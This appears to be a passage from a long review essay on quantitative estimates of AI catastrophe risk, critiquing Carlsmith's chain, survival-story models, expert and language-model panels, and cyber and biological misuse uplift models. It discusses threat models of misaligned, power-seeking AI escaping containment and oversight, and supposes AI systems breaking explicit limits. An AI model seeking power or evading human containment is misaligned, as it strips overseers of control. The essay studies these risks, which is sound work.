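Bates's estimate fell from 18.7% to 1.6% entirely because he used a different kind of average. When the steps are drawn independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so the ordinary average of his 5,000 randomly sampled results must be close to the original 18.7%. Bates acknowledges that it is debatable whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, and he notes that the simple mean and the median are both higher.

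Geometric averages are more reasonable for combining the opinions of several forecasters. Some statisticians favour averaging forecasters' odds this way because it gives more weight to a forecaster who is confident that something is very unlikely. But Bates describes his results as possible worlds, and many of the artificial forecasts combine answers that no single respondent would have given together. Somebody who is pessimistic about alignment may well be pessimistic about containment too, and random mixing removes that connection.

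The spread of his results is more useful than the 1.6%. If most plausible worlds are fairly safe and a few are very dangerous, it helps to find out which kind we live in. Bates found that, among the questions about out-of-control AI, the best one for telling them apart was whether people could contain a misbehaving system. His self-described experts put the chance of failing to contain one at 76%, compared with 57% for the whole group, and this difference explains most of the gap between the experts' overall risk of 29.6% and the group's 18.7%. A funder who accepted these answers would have a reason to fund containment research before another forecast of when AGI will arrive. But there were only 42 respondents, all from a community that formed around concern about AI, so the results do little more than suggest where to look.

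### Other routes to disaster, and to survival

Even a perfect estimate of Carlsmith's chain would leave out other catastrophes. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound because someone might release a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that lacks one of his three properties might still seek power. He also sets aside catastrophes in which people use AI to do harm, and the gradual weakening of society that Kasirzadeh describes could happen without a power-seeking machine. If three other routes each had a 2% chance, and no two of the four could occur together, the total would rise from Carlsmith's 5% to 11%.

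Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* lists four ways in which humanity might survive. Researchers may never manage to build extremely powerful AI, or people may ban it. If it is built, its goals may be harmless, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy humanity. In this model humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of the four probabilities of failure.

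| Chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail (technical limit, ban, alignment, oversight) | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

The model is meant to make optimists explain what they are relying on. Someone who gives an 80% chance that extremely powerful AI never appears must be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk at or below 5%. This is a good challenge to anyone who thinks the risk is negligible but has never said why. However, the model covers a few thousand years, and it counts a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as destruction. A person who finds 5% too high for this century might accept it for that longer period.

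The table also shows how much moderate disagreements grow when multiplied. The people in the first and last rows differ by a factor of nine in how likely they think each story is to succeed, but by a factor of 6,561 in the chance of destruction. (The paper describes this as a difference in the chance of survival, which in fact differs only about threefold.)

The result from the row of 50% figures depends on how the list was drawn up, not on evidence about AI, so the row isn't a neutral starting point for someone who knows nothing. If disaster requires six steps, each with a 50% chance, the risk is 1.6%. If survival instead required four things to go right, each with a 50% chance, the risk would be 94%.

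Grossi (2025) shows in *What are the odds?* how the details of such a list can change the answer. Some methods of oversight would use aligned AI to watch other AI, so they would not help if alignment had failed. If these methods provided half of the 50% chance of successful oversight, that chance would fall to 25%, and the risk in the second row would rise from 6.25% to 9.4%. That is an increase of half, although Grossi describes it as about a third. If another part of oversight depended on a successful ban, the risk would reach 10.4%.

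The formula doesn't need correcting, because Cappelen and his co-authors already ask for the chance of oversight on the assumption that alignment has failed. Grossi's example is a useful warning that someone who fills in 50% may not have considered how many methods of oversight that assumption rules out.

His objection to the list's completeness is harder to answer. Cappelen and his co-authors suggest that one could add a fifth entry for all other survival stories. Giving that entry a 50% chance would halve the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. But if it covered four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the risk would be 0.39%. Nobody knows how many unknown stories there are, so there is no way to tell which of these figures to use.

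Grossi also points out that trying to use one layer of safety may weaken another. After nuclear accidents, public alarm held back work on new reactors, and he suggests that this left the world with older and less safe ones. A failed attempt to ban AI might likewise leave oversight research out of date when powerful systems arrive. If the chance of a technical limit is 50%, of a ban 10%, and of successful alignment and oversight 50% each, the risk that all four fail is 11.3%. A campaign that raised the chance of a ban to 30%, but lowered the chance of oversight to 30% if the ban failed, would increase the risk to 12.3%. Judging such a policy requires knowing its effect on every layer, which a chain with only one set of figures does not show.

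In his commentary *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes using both kinds of chain together. An argument like Carlsmith's tends to underestimate the risk because it leaves out some ways humanity could be destroyed, while a list of survival stories tends to overestimate it because it leaves out some ways to survive. One omitted way to survive, in Dung's example, is a world with many powerful AI systems, most of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. The first method would then give a lower bound on the risk and the second an upper bound. If the lower bound exceeded the upper one, at least one estimate would have to be wrong.

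Treating Carlsmith's estimate as a lower bound is a useful test of consistency. Someone who accepted his revised 10% by 2070 could not also accept 6.25% over thousands of years, as long as both figures counted the same outcomes as a catastrophe. But leaving out routes to catastrophe makes his estimate too low only if his six probabilities are right. If he has overestimated several of them, the true risk could easily be below 5%.

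In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. One lists the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, and would be surprised if the friend stayed away for any other reason. This comparison is too favourable to their method, because we know why people usually miss parties from having seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive the arrival of machines more powerful than itself.

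### What the panels estimate

The figures in these chains come from one person's judgment, a small survey, or examples chosen to illustrate a point. Larger panels at least show how widely a view is held. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks over the five years from late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see each other's estimates and reasons, and may then revise their own.

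On average, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments continued as usual. They gave the highest figure, 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. With practical and cost-effective precautions, that estimate fell to 12%, and five risks remained above 10%.

The study defines "catastrophic" much more broadly than Carlsmith does, so its figures sound far worse than his without necessarily implying a greater risk. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to things like democracy. Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion by Carlsmith's figures, would have qualified on cost alone. An expert who expected an expensive cyberattack and one who expected a pandemic could both have answered 20%. The study therefore provides little evidence about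 the chance of mass death, and even less about extinction.

One also cannot combine the 18 risks to find the chance that at least one leads to a catastrophe. At exactly 10% each, that chance would be 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts to estimate this combined chance, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Their comparison of the two scenarios is more informative, although they described the precautions so briefly that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

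When the research group AI Impacts surveyed a large number of machine-learning researchers about extinction in 2023, their answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Some researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate was higher. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent. But a vivid cause seems to have made the disaster easier to believe in, and a chain of premises may have the same effect because it describes several vivid causes.

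The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on earlier questions. Saeri and colleagues cite an estimate from the tournament of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century. The superforecasters were much less worried than the specialists, and long discussions did not bring them to agreement, even though the two groups agreed on many predictions about how AI would develop. Their disagreement about extinction must therefore come largely from something else, perhaps from how much each group trusts long arguments about unprecedented events.

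Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave the same survey question to 241 models from 33 developers. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their estimates but widened their stated uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk. Language models are no substitute for a panel because their answers are not independent. Developers train them on much of the same human writing, including the debate about this question.

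### Can such estimates be trusted?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They consider three grounds for trusting a probability. An inductive estimate relies on similar past cases, and there are none for extinction by AI. A deductive estimate follows from a well-tested theory, as the date of an eclipse does, and no such theory covers how societies and advanced machines will behave. A subjective estimate deserves trust if the forecasters have shown that they are good at making such judgments, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody has shown this for events of this kind.

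The tournament's shorter-term questions are the obvious place to look for such skill, and many have now been resolved. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve on several benchmarks, especially in mathematics. This is good evidence about forecasts of AI capabilities, and a reason to adjust the panels' expectations of further progress upwards, at least on the same kind of benchmark.

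A good forecasting record is much weaker evidence about extinction, partly because ordinary scoring barely penalizes errors about rare events. A common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 10% will do worse than one who says 1% by an average of only 0.0081. Saying 60% for an event with an even chance worsens the average score slightly more, by 0.01. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every rare danger tenfold and still have an excellent record.

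A long list of rare events would eventually expose the exaggeration. With 300 independent events, a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance expects about three to happen, while one who gives each 0.1% expects fewer than one. If none happened, that would be good evidence for the second forecaster, because the chance of no events is 5% under the first forecast and 74% under the second. But the list would only test skill at predicting those kinds of event, and someone good at estimating rare bank failures may have no idea whether a misaligned AI could disempower humanity.

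Extinction itself is of almost no use for scoring forecasts. If it happens, nobody will be left to compare them. If it doesn't happen this century, that will barely distinguish a forecaster who said 3% from one who said 0.3%. Someone who had considered the two equally credible would still give the one who said 3% a 49% chance of being the better forecaster.

Benchmark forecasts bear most directly on Carlsmith's first premise, that systems of the relevant kind will become possible. Raising its probability from 65% to 100% increases his result only from 5% to 8%. Faster progress may also raise the later probabilities by leaving people less time to correct mistakes, but we can't infer by how much from a forecaster's success in predicting mathematics scores. None of the panels has a comparable record of predicting whether deployed systems will seek power or whether people will stop them.

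Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that nobody has demonstrated the skill that an estimate of extinction would require. The best reply is that refusing to estimate is not neutral. A government that spends nothing on a danger acts as if the danger were very unlikely or would do little harm, and this judgment rests on no better forecasting record than Carlsmith's 5%. Partial evidence can also make one estimate more reasonable than another without making either reliable. For example, if AI systems repeatedly broke explicit limits in ordinary use, it would be reasonable to raise the probability of the fourth premise, even though we could not calculate the size of the increase from past catastrophes.

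This reply supports making estimates, but it doesn't justify treating them as measurements. A minister who is told that the risk is 5% should not treat it like a 5% chance of flooding calculated from a century of river records. She can learn more by asking two advisers to estimate each probability in the same chain. If one arrives at 1% and the other at 20% because they disagree about whether a damaging system could be contained, she knows to ask about containment next, even if she isn't convinced that either final number is right.

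## Quantified scenarios of cyber and biological misuse

Someone who misuses AI to break into computers or make a pathogen must succeed at several steps in turn, as in Carlsmith's chain. Nobody has observed the later steps of that chain, in which machines take power from humanity, but many of the steps in misuse are familiar. Security researchers have records of ordinary cyber attacks, and scientists can test in a laboratory whether an AI system makes a task easier. They call this help "uplift", meaning the increase in a person's or group's success at a task from using AI.

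Developers mostly test what a system can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a test score is an input to a risk model, not its output. A system could pass every hacking test yet add little damage if the tasks it makes easier were not what limited attackers. Modellers have borrowed methods from safety engineering to turn test scores into estimates of harm.

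### Trees and networks

Engineers build a fault tree by starting from the event they fear and working back to its causes. For example, a hospital loses all power if the grid fails and the back-up generator doesn't run, and the generator doesn't run if it has a mechanical fault or no fuel. Suppose the grid has a 10% chance of failing in a given year and, when it fails, the generator has a 5% chance of a fault and a 2% chance of an empty tank. If the two generator problems are independent, the chance that the generator doesn't run is 5% + 2% − 0.1% = 6.9%. The hospital's chance of losing all power that year is a tenth of this, or 0.69%.

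An event tree works forward from a single starting event. After the grid fails, the generator either starts or doesn't, and if it doesn't, staff either move the patients in time or don't. If staff succeed 80% of the time, a grid failure leads to harm with probability 6.9% × 20%, or about 1.4%.

Simple trees of this kind give the wrong answer if the same flood can cut off the grid and disable the generator. A Bayesian network can represent such a common cause. Each node is a variable, arrows show which variables influence which, and a table gives the probability of each state of a node for every combination of its causes' states. Evidence about one node then changes the probabilities of the others.

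Suppose an attacker's AI system is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that the attacker succeeds at any given step 80% of the time with a strong system and 40% with a weak one. Before the first attempt, each step has a 60% chance of success. After one success, the probability that the system is strong rises to two-thirds, which raises the chance of success at the next step to 67%.

Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation and three other sectors combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. Developers can rarely offer such guarantees for AI, because they train a system on data rather than designing its internal workings part by part.

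### From test scores to damage

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines these tools in a six-step method. The first step is to choose scenarios, since nobody can model every possible attack. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.

Modelers then break the scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds at every step, and the damage from each successful attempt. Suppose ten attackers each make ten attempts a year, and every attempt has five steps. If each step has a 60% chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of passing all five is 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 7.8%. On average, about 7.8 of the 100 attempts would succeed each year.

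The third step is to set these values for a world without useful AI, drawing on historical data and expert review. The modellers can then ask how AI would change them:

| Change from the world without AI | Successes per year |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8 |
| One step rises to 70% | 9.1 |
| One step rises to 100% | 13.0 |
| Every step rises to 70% | 16.8 |
| Every step rises to 70% and attempts double | 33.6 |

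A little help at every step provides more uplift than perfect help at one step, so a test of a single skill could miss most of the uplift even if it measured that skill accurately.

The fourth step is to choose an indicator of AI capability, such as a benchmark, and the fifth is to ask experts how each level of performance would change each factor. For example, an expert might judge that a system able to solve a medium-difficulty task would raise the probability of success at one stage of an attack from 60% to 65%, and that one able to solve the hardest task would raise it to 75%. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They revise these figures after a discussion, in a variant of the Delphi method.

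This mapping from scores to factors is the most attractive part of the method and also the most doubtful. If it holds, developers can test a new system and use its scores to estimate its effect on risk without consulting the experts again. But it holds only if benchmark scores predict how much a system would help a real attacker, and the experts usually have little evidence about that.

Finally, a computer simulation incorporates the experts' uncertainty into the damage estimate. It draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, calculates the annual damage, and repeats this many times across all the experts. This produces a range of possible damage, from which the modellers can calculate the expected harm. They could then claim, for example, that if a system scores above a certain level, they are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion.

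Expected harm can differ greatly from the typical result. If four-fifths of the draws give damage of $1 million and the rest give $50 million, the average is $10.8 million, and almost all of it comes from the $50 million draws.

### Nine cyber scenarios

A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyber attack, from amateur fraud to espionage by states. It uses the benchmarks Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 tasks based on real software flaws. In seven of the nine scenarios, the researchers estimated that attackers with the best AI of late 2025 would do more damage than attackers without AI. Systems able to solve every benchmark task would raise the damage significantly further.

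All four factors contributed to the increase, so AI seems to help attackers attack more often and succeed more often. The researchers found no consistent pattern in whether novices or skilled attackers gained more. This is evidence against focusing only on novices, but it is weak because of where the estimates came from.

Seven out of nine is also less striking than it sounds, because the researchers kept only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The proportion therefore can't show how many kinds of attack AI makes worse.

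Human experts estimated the uplift in only one scenario, a ransomware attack on smaller firms. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert needed to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability, with ranges and reasons. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make the estimates while playing five different cybersecurity experts. One human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

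In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human experts'. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Total damage is the product of several such quantities, so if its estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success were each 70% lower, its estimate of total damage would be 37 times lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

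Nobody knows whether the human experts' estimates or the language model's are closer to the truth, and both sets contain signs of error. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert ignored the baseline. Another expert gave the same estimates for every level of AI capability. The language model's uplift estimates were sometimes lower for a system that could solve a harder task, even though its instructions specified that the system could also solve all the easier ones.

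Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that critics can point to the specific estimates they dispute, which is a good reason to publish even poor numbers. A security team could also use the model to look for the steps where AI helps attackers most, though the team would need to check that the answer did not depend on one doubtful estimate.

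The damage in all nine scenarios is measured in dollars, so the models do not estimate the chance of mass death. Using them to assess catastrophic risk would require adding scenarios in which an attack kills huge numbers of people, and past losses from fraud and ransomware provide little evidence about those.

### Thresholds, systems and stories

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the limits that developers set for themselves. It finds that many companies promise extra safeguards once a system gives attackers "meaningful" or "significant" help, without saying how much that is. Companies also tend to compare a new system with existing AI rather than with a world without AI. If each of five successive systems raises the number of successful attacks by 20%, none looks alarming compared with the one before, but together they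 raise it by about 150%.

Jackson and colleagues propose breaking such a threshold into measurable variables and connecting them in a Bayesian network that also includes defences. Modellers can enter an expert's opinion as if it were a small set of observations. Suppose an expert estimates that a step succeeds 30% of the time, and the modellers give this estimate the weight of 20 trials, or six imaginary successes. If real tests then produce six successes in ten attempts, the combined estimate is 12 successes in 30 trials, or 40%. The expert's opinion matters less as real evidence accumulates.

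Murray and colleagues also draw their scenarios as Bayesian networks, but use them only to calculate the overall chance of a successful attack. The networks contain too little information to infer the chance of success at one step from the result of another. A fuller network could do this, but it would need many more numbers. For example, a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with phishing, but do not propose a single definitive threshold.

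*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system. Assessors use a workbook to examine the system's capabilities, knowledge of particular fields, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the system. To estimate likelihood, they multiply the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm.

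The results are broad probability bands. Suppose two assessors agree on 50% for the capability and 10% for misuse, but one puts the last probability at 3% and the other at 8%. Their totals, 0.15% and 0.4%, both fall in a band from 0.1% to 1%. Bands avoid false precision, but they can hide the effect of a precaution. Halving the second assessor's risk, for example, would leave it in the same band.

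Examining a system feature by feature may reveal dangers that a short list of familiar attacks omits, though Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) look for unfamiliar dangers with two teams. One writes detailed stories of disasters that have never happened. The other, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how likely each disaster is and what it would cost. American law already requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks.

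Their model divides disasters into those that have happened, those that have only been imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Disasters occur at random at some average rate, and each has a random cost, so the expected annual loss is the rate multiplied by the average cost. If a familiar kind of disaster happens once a decade and costs $10 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. If the writers then imagine another kind that would cost $500 billion, and the underwriters expect it once a century, it adds $5 billion a year. An estimate based only on history would miss five-sixths of the total.

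But if the underwriters had guessed that the new disaster would happen once in a thousand years, it would add only $0.5 billion. A story can bring a danger to their attention, but it doesn't give them data on how often to expect it. Carpenter and colleagues argue that their process would also temper exaggerated fears, because underwriters can assign a low probability to an implausible story once its details are clear. But details can also raise the estimate, as they seem to have done when AI researchers rated extinction as more likely after reading a specific cause for it. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent, which would stop writers from rating their own stories but would not make the stories less vivid.

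### Dependent steps and moving defenders

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what risk models still lack. One concern was that benchmarks saturate, meaning AI systems solve nearly all of the tasks. In May 2024 GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. Once a system solves every task, a risk model based on the benchmark must assign the same damage to it and to every stronger successor. Modellers then need a harder benchmark and a new round of expert estimates.

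Most current models also treat their parameters as independent, although AI capabilities tend to improve together. As in Carlsmith's chain, this can make the result far too low. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the attacker's system is equally likely to give an 80% chance of success at every step or a 40% chance at every step. Then 100 attempts produce 16.9 successes on average, compared with 7.8 if the chance is 60% at every step. Ignoring the dependence would cause about as large an error as ignoring a rise from 60% to 70% at every step.

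Murray and colleagues reduce the problem of dependence between steps by asking experts for the chance of success at each step, given the benchmark result and success at the previous step. To model all the dependencies, experts would have to consider how each pair of parameters is related, and there are 10 pairs among five parameters and 45 among ten. Some of the workshop's participants doubted that adding detail was worthwhile when the data were so poor. A simpler model may give a more reliable answer, even though it leaves out factors known to be real.

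Defenders also respond to attacks, which most of the models leave out. Suppose AI raises attackers' chance of success at every step from 60% to 70%, and defenders then halve it at one step. The number of successful attacks falls from 16.8 to 8.4, almost its level before AI. The attackers may then find a way around the new defence. Modellers could include these reactions, but only by adding more uncertain parameters, and the arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form the loop needed to show each side responding to the other. They could instead keep the model simple and update it often, although participants worried that the field has too few resources to keep up.

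Even a good model of nine scenarios leaves out every other scenario. The workshop participants concluded that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds on the total risk. A government can use a lower bound to show that a danger deserves attention, but not to show that a system is safe. As with Carlsmith's chain, the estimate is a lower bound only if the modellers haven't overestimated the risk from the scenarios they included.

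Few experts understand both AI and cyber attacks, so using language models as estimators could make it practical to cover many more scenarios. But the models would then be estimating the danger of systems like themselves, and five personas of one model would share its mistakes.

Participants therefore favoured building several imperfect models and comparing them. If one model estimates annual damage at $10 million and another at $200 million, but precaution A prevents more damage than precaution B in both, a government with money for only one precaution has a reason to choose A. The reason is stronger if the models have different structures and sources, because two models that omit the same scenario can produce the same wrong ranking.

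Workshop participants also warned that as attackers adopt AI, attacks carried out without it will become harder to find. Without recent examples of such attacks, modellers will have no up-to-date baseline and may have to recruit people and measure uplift directly.

### A trial with novices

Direct measurement is especially valuable for biological misuse because there are so few past attacks to learn from. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with the internet but no language models, or with both. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

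The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, making no difference, or more than doubling it.

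Too few people finished for the trial to distinguish these possibilities. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial. They estimated from this that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 task stages the researchers tracked.

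Hong and colleagues call this benefit modest, but it would compound into a large one if it applied at every step of a chain. Multiplying 60% by 1.42 gives about 85%, and five steps at that rate would raise the successes in the abstract example from 7.8 to about 45. The trial's completion rates show no sign of such a large combined effect, although with only nine completions in total they are weak evidence about its size. This is a good reason to measure the whole sequence as well as the separate steps.

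The trial also provides a rare check on expert predictions of uplift. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with language models. Both figures were far too high. But the ratio between them, 2.25, lies within the trial's confidence interval, so the forecasters may have been right about the uplift while underestimating how hard the tasks were.

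The gap between benchmarks and laboratory results is a more serious problem for methods that derive uplift from test scores. The best language models had already outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. In the trial, they gave useful instructions for growing cells but often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for another task. Experts might have noticed these errors, but novices often didn't know enough to catch them. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A method that converts scores into uplift would therefore have to specify who is using the system, since the same score may imply different uplift for a novice and a trained biologist.

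Even a precise version of such a trial would supply only one part of a risk model. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, and they did not ask participants to combine the tasks into a complete project. The trial also can't show how many people would attempt an attack or how much harm a successful one would cause. In work described by Murray and colleagues, Righetti tries to connect these parts by asking how much the chance of a deliberate epidemic would rise if more science students could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. A trial can improve the estimate of how many students could make one, but the other estimates still depend on judgment.

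The models in the trial included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the last weeks. Their developers' safety classifiers, which are meant to block dangerous requests, were switched off. All of these models now have successors, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to novices with four hours of training in using mid-2025 models, and more capable models or more practised users could exceed it. A new trial of the same tasks would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

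## Cost–benefit models of AI catastrophe

The cyber models estimate damage in dollars. A cost–benefit model of extinction also has to put a value on lives, to compare a risk of death with the cost of reducing it or with the wealth that AI might bring. These models take the probability of catastrophe as given, often from surveys of AI researchers, and calculate how much a society should pay for safety, or how much risk it should accept in return for faster growth and better medicine.

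### What a small risk is worth

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It measures what people would pay for small reductions in risk, and hardly anyone would accept it in exchange for certain death. US agencies use figures of about $10 million or more when assessing safety policies.

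At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the $85,000 that the American economy produces per person each year. But people can't keep paying in proportion as the risk grows, because each dollar they give up hurts more than the last. Economists call this the diminishing marginal utility of consumption, and they measure how quickly it diminishes with a parameter called relative risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and total utility has no upper limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility has an upper limit, as it does whenever γ is above 1.

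### Jones's rule for spending

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies these ideas to AI safety. He is the economist whose equation for research growth appears in the models of self-improvement. In his model, a person with income y spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. The risk of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. If extinction doesn't happen, the person has a future worth V, which β discounts to today. The person chooses x to maximise:

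u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

At the best x, the utility lost by giving up one more dollar, u′(c), equals the gain from the lower risk, −δ′(x)βV. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives:

x/c = [−δ′(x)x/δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV/(u′(c)c)]

In words, spending relative to consumption equals effectiveness times risk times the value of life. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth roughly 180 years of consumption.

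Jones first calculates a lower bound by assuming a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, which means that doubling a budget would cut the risk from 1% to about 0.99%. The bound is then 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. He calls the effectiveness figure plausible but gives no data for it. If it were 0.001, the bound would be 0.18%.

For the full model, he assumes that γ is 2 and the danger arrives in ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The optimum falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. Counting the welfare of one future generation as large as the present population raises the optimum to 29.5%.

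Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn evenly from wide ranges: a risk of 0 to 2%, a removable share of 0 to 100%, a life worth $5 million to $15 million, and a danger 5 to 20 years away. Spending a year's GDP could eliminate 0 to 99% of the removable risk. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. These results depend on the ranges he chose. For example, when he raised the maximum risk to 10%, average optimal spending rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs where it was zero fell to 13%.

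### Does the money work?

Surveys and government guidance at least provide figures for the risk and the value of life, but there is no comparable source for the effectiveness of spending. Nobody has spent even a hundredth of a year's GDP on AI safety, and Jones cites no study of how much any amount of spending has reduced the risk.

His annual figures also seem to contain a mistake about time. He calculates that eliminating all the removable risk in the baseline is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and eliminates only two-thirds of that risk. The model includes ten years of effects from the spending, but compares the value of life with a single year of consumption. The table shows how the optimum changes with effectiveness, first as Jones solves the model and then with the cost counted in all ten years.

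| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate | Optimal yearly spending, Jones's solution | With ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.9% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 50% (baseline) | 15.8% | 0 |
| 20% | 7.2% | 0 |
| 15% | 0 | 0 |

In Jones's solution, spending first rises as it becomes less effective, because society needs more of it to achieve the same reduction in risk. As effectiveness drops further, spending falls quickly, reaching zero when spending a year's GDP would eliminate about 15% of the removable risk. If the costs last ten years, it reaches zero at about 81%. The lower bound needs the same correction, since 1.8% of one year's consumption, spread over a decade, is 0.18% a year.

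Large spending on safety could still be justified after the correction. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median risk of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk and his other baseline values, the corrected optimum is about 8% of GDP a year. But the corrected result does not support the claim that a 1% risk already justifies spending on this scale, and the 8% figure itself depends on a guess about what the money would achieve.

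### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones supports his case by comparing AI risk to the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States lost about 4% of GDP while responding to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable to reduce a risk from AI that is at least as large. He acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount.

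The difference in length has a large effect. At the same rate, a 1% risk would justify losing about 13% of one year's GDP. Spread over ten years, that is 1.3% a year, a twelfth of his baseline optimum.

The 0.3% is also the wrong figure for judging the benefit of the sacrifice, because it counts the people who died despite the precautions, not the deaths that the precautions prevented. In an earlier paper with Hall and Klenow, Jones estimated that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%. That estimate is for avoiding the pandemic entirely, which was not possible, so the 4% of GDP that the country lost neither confirms nor refutes it.

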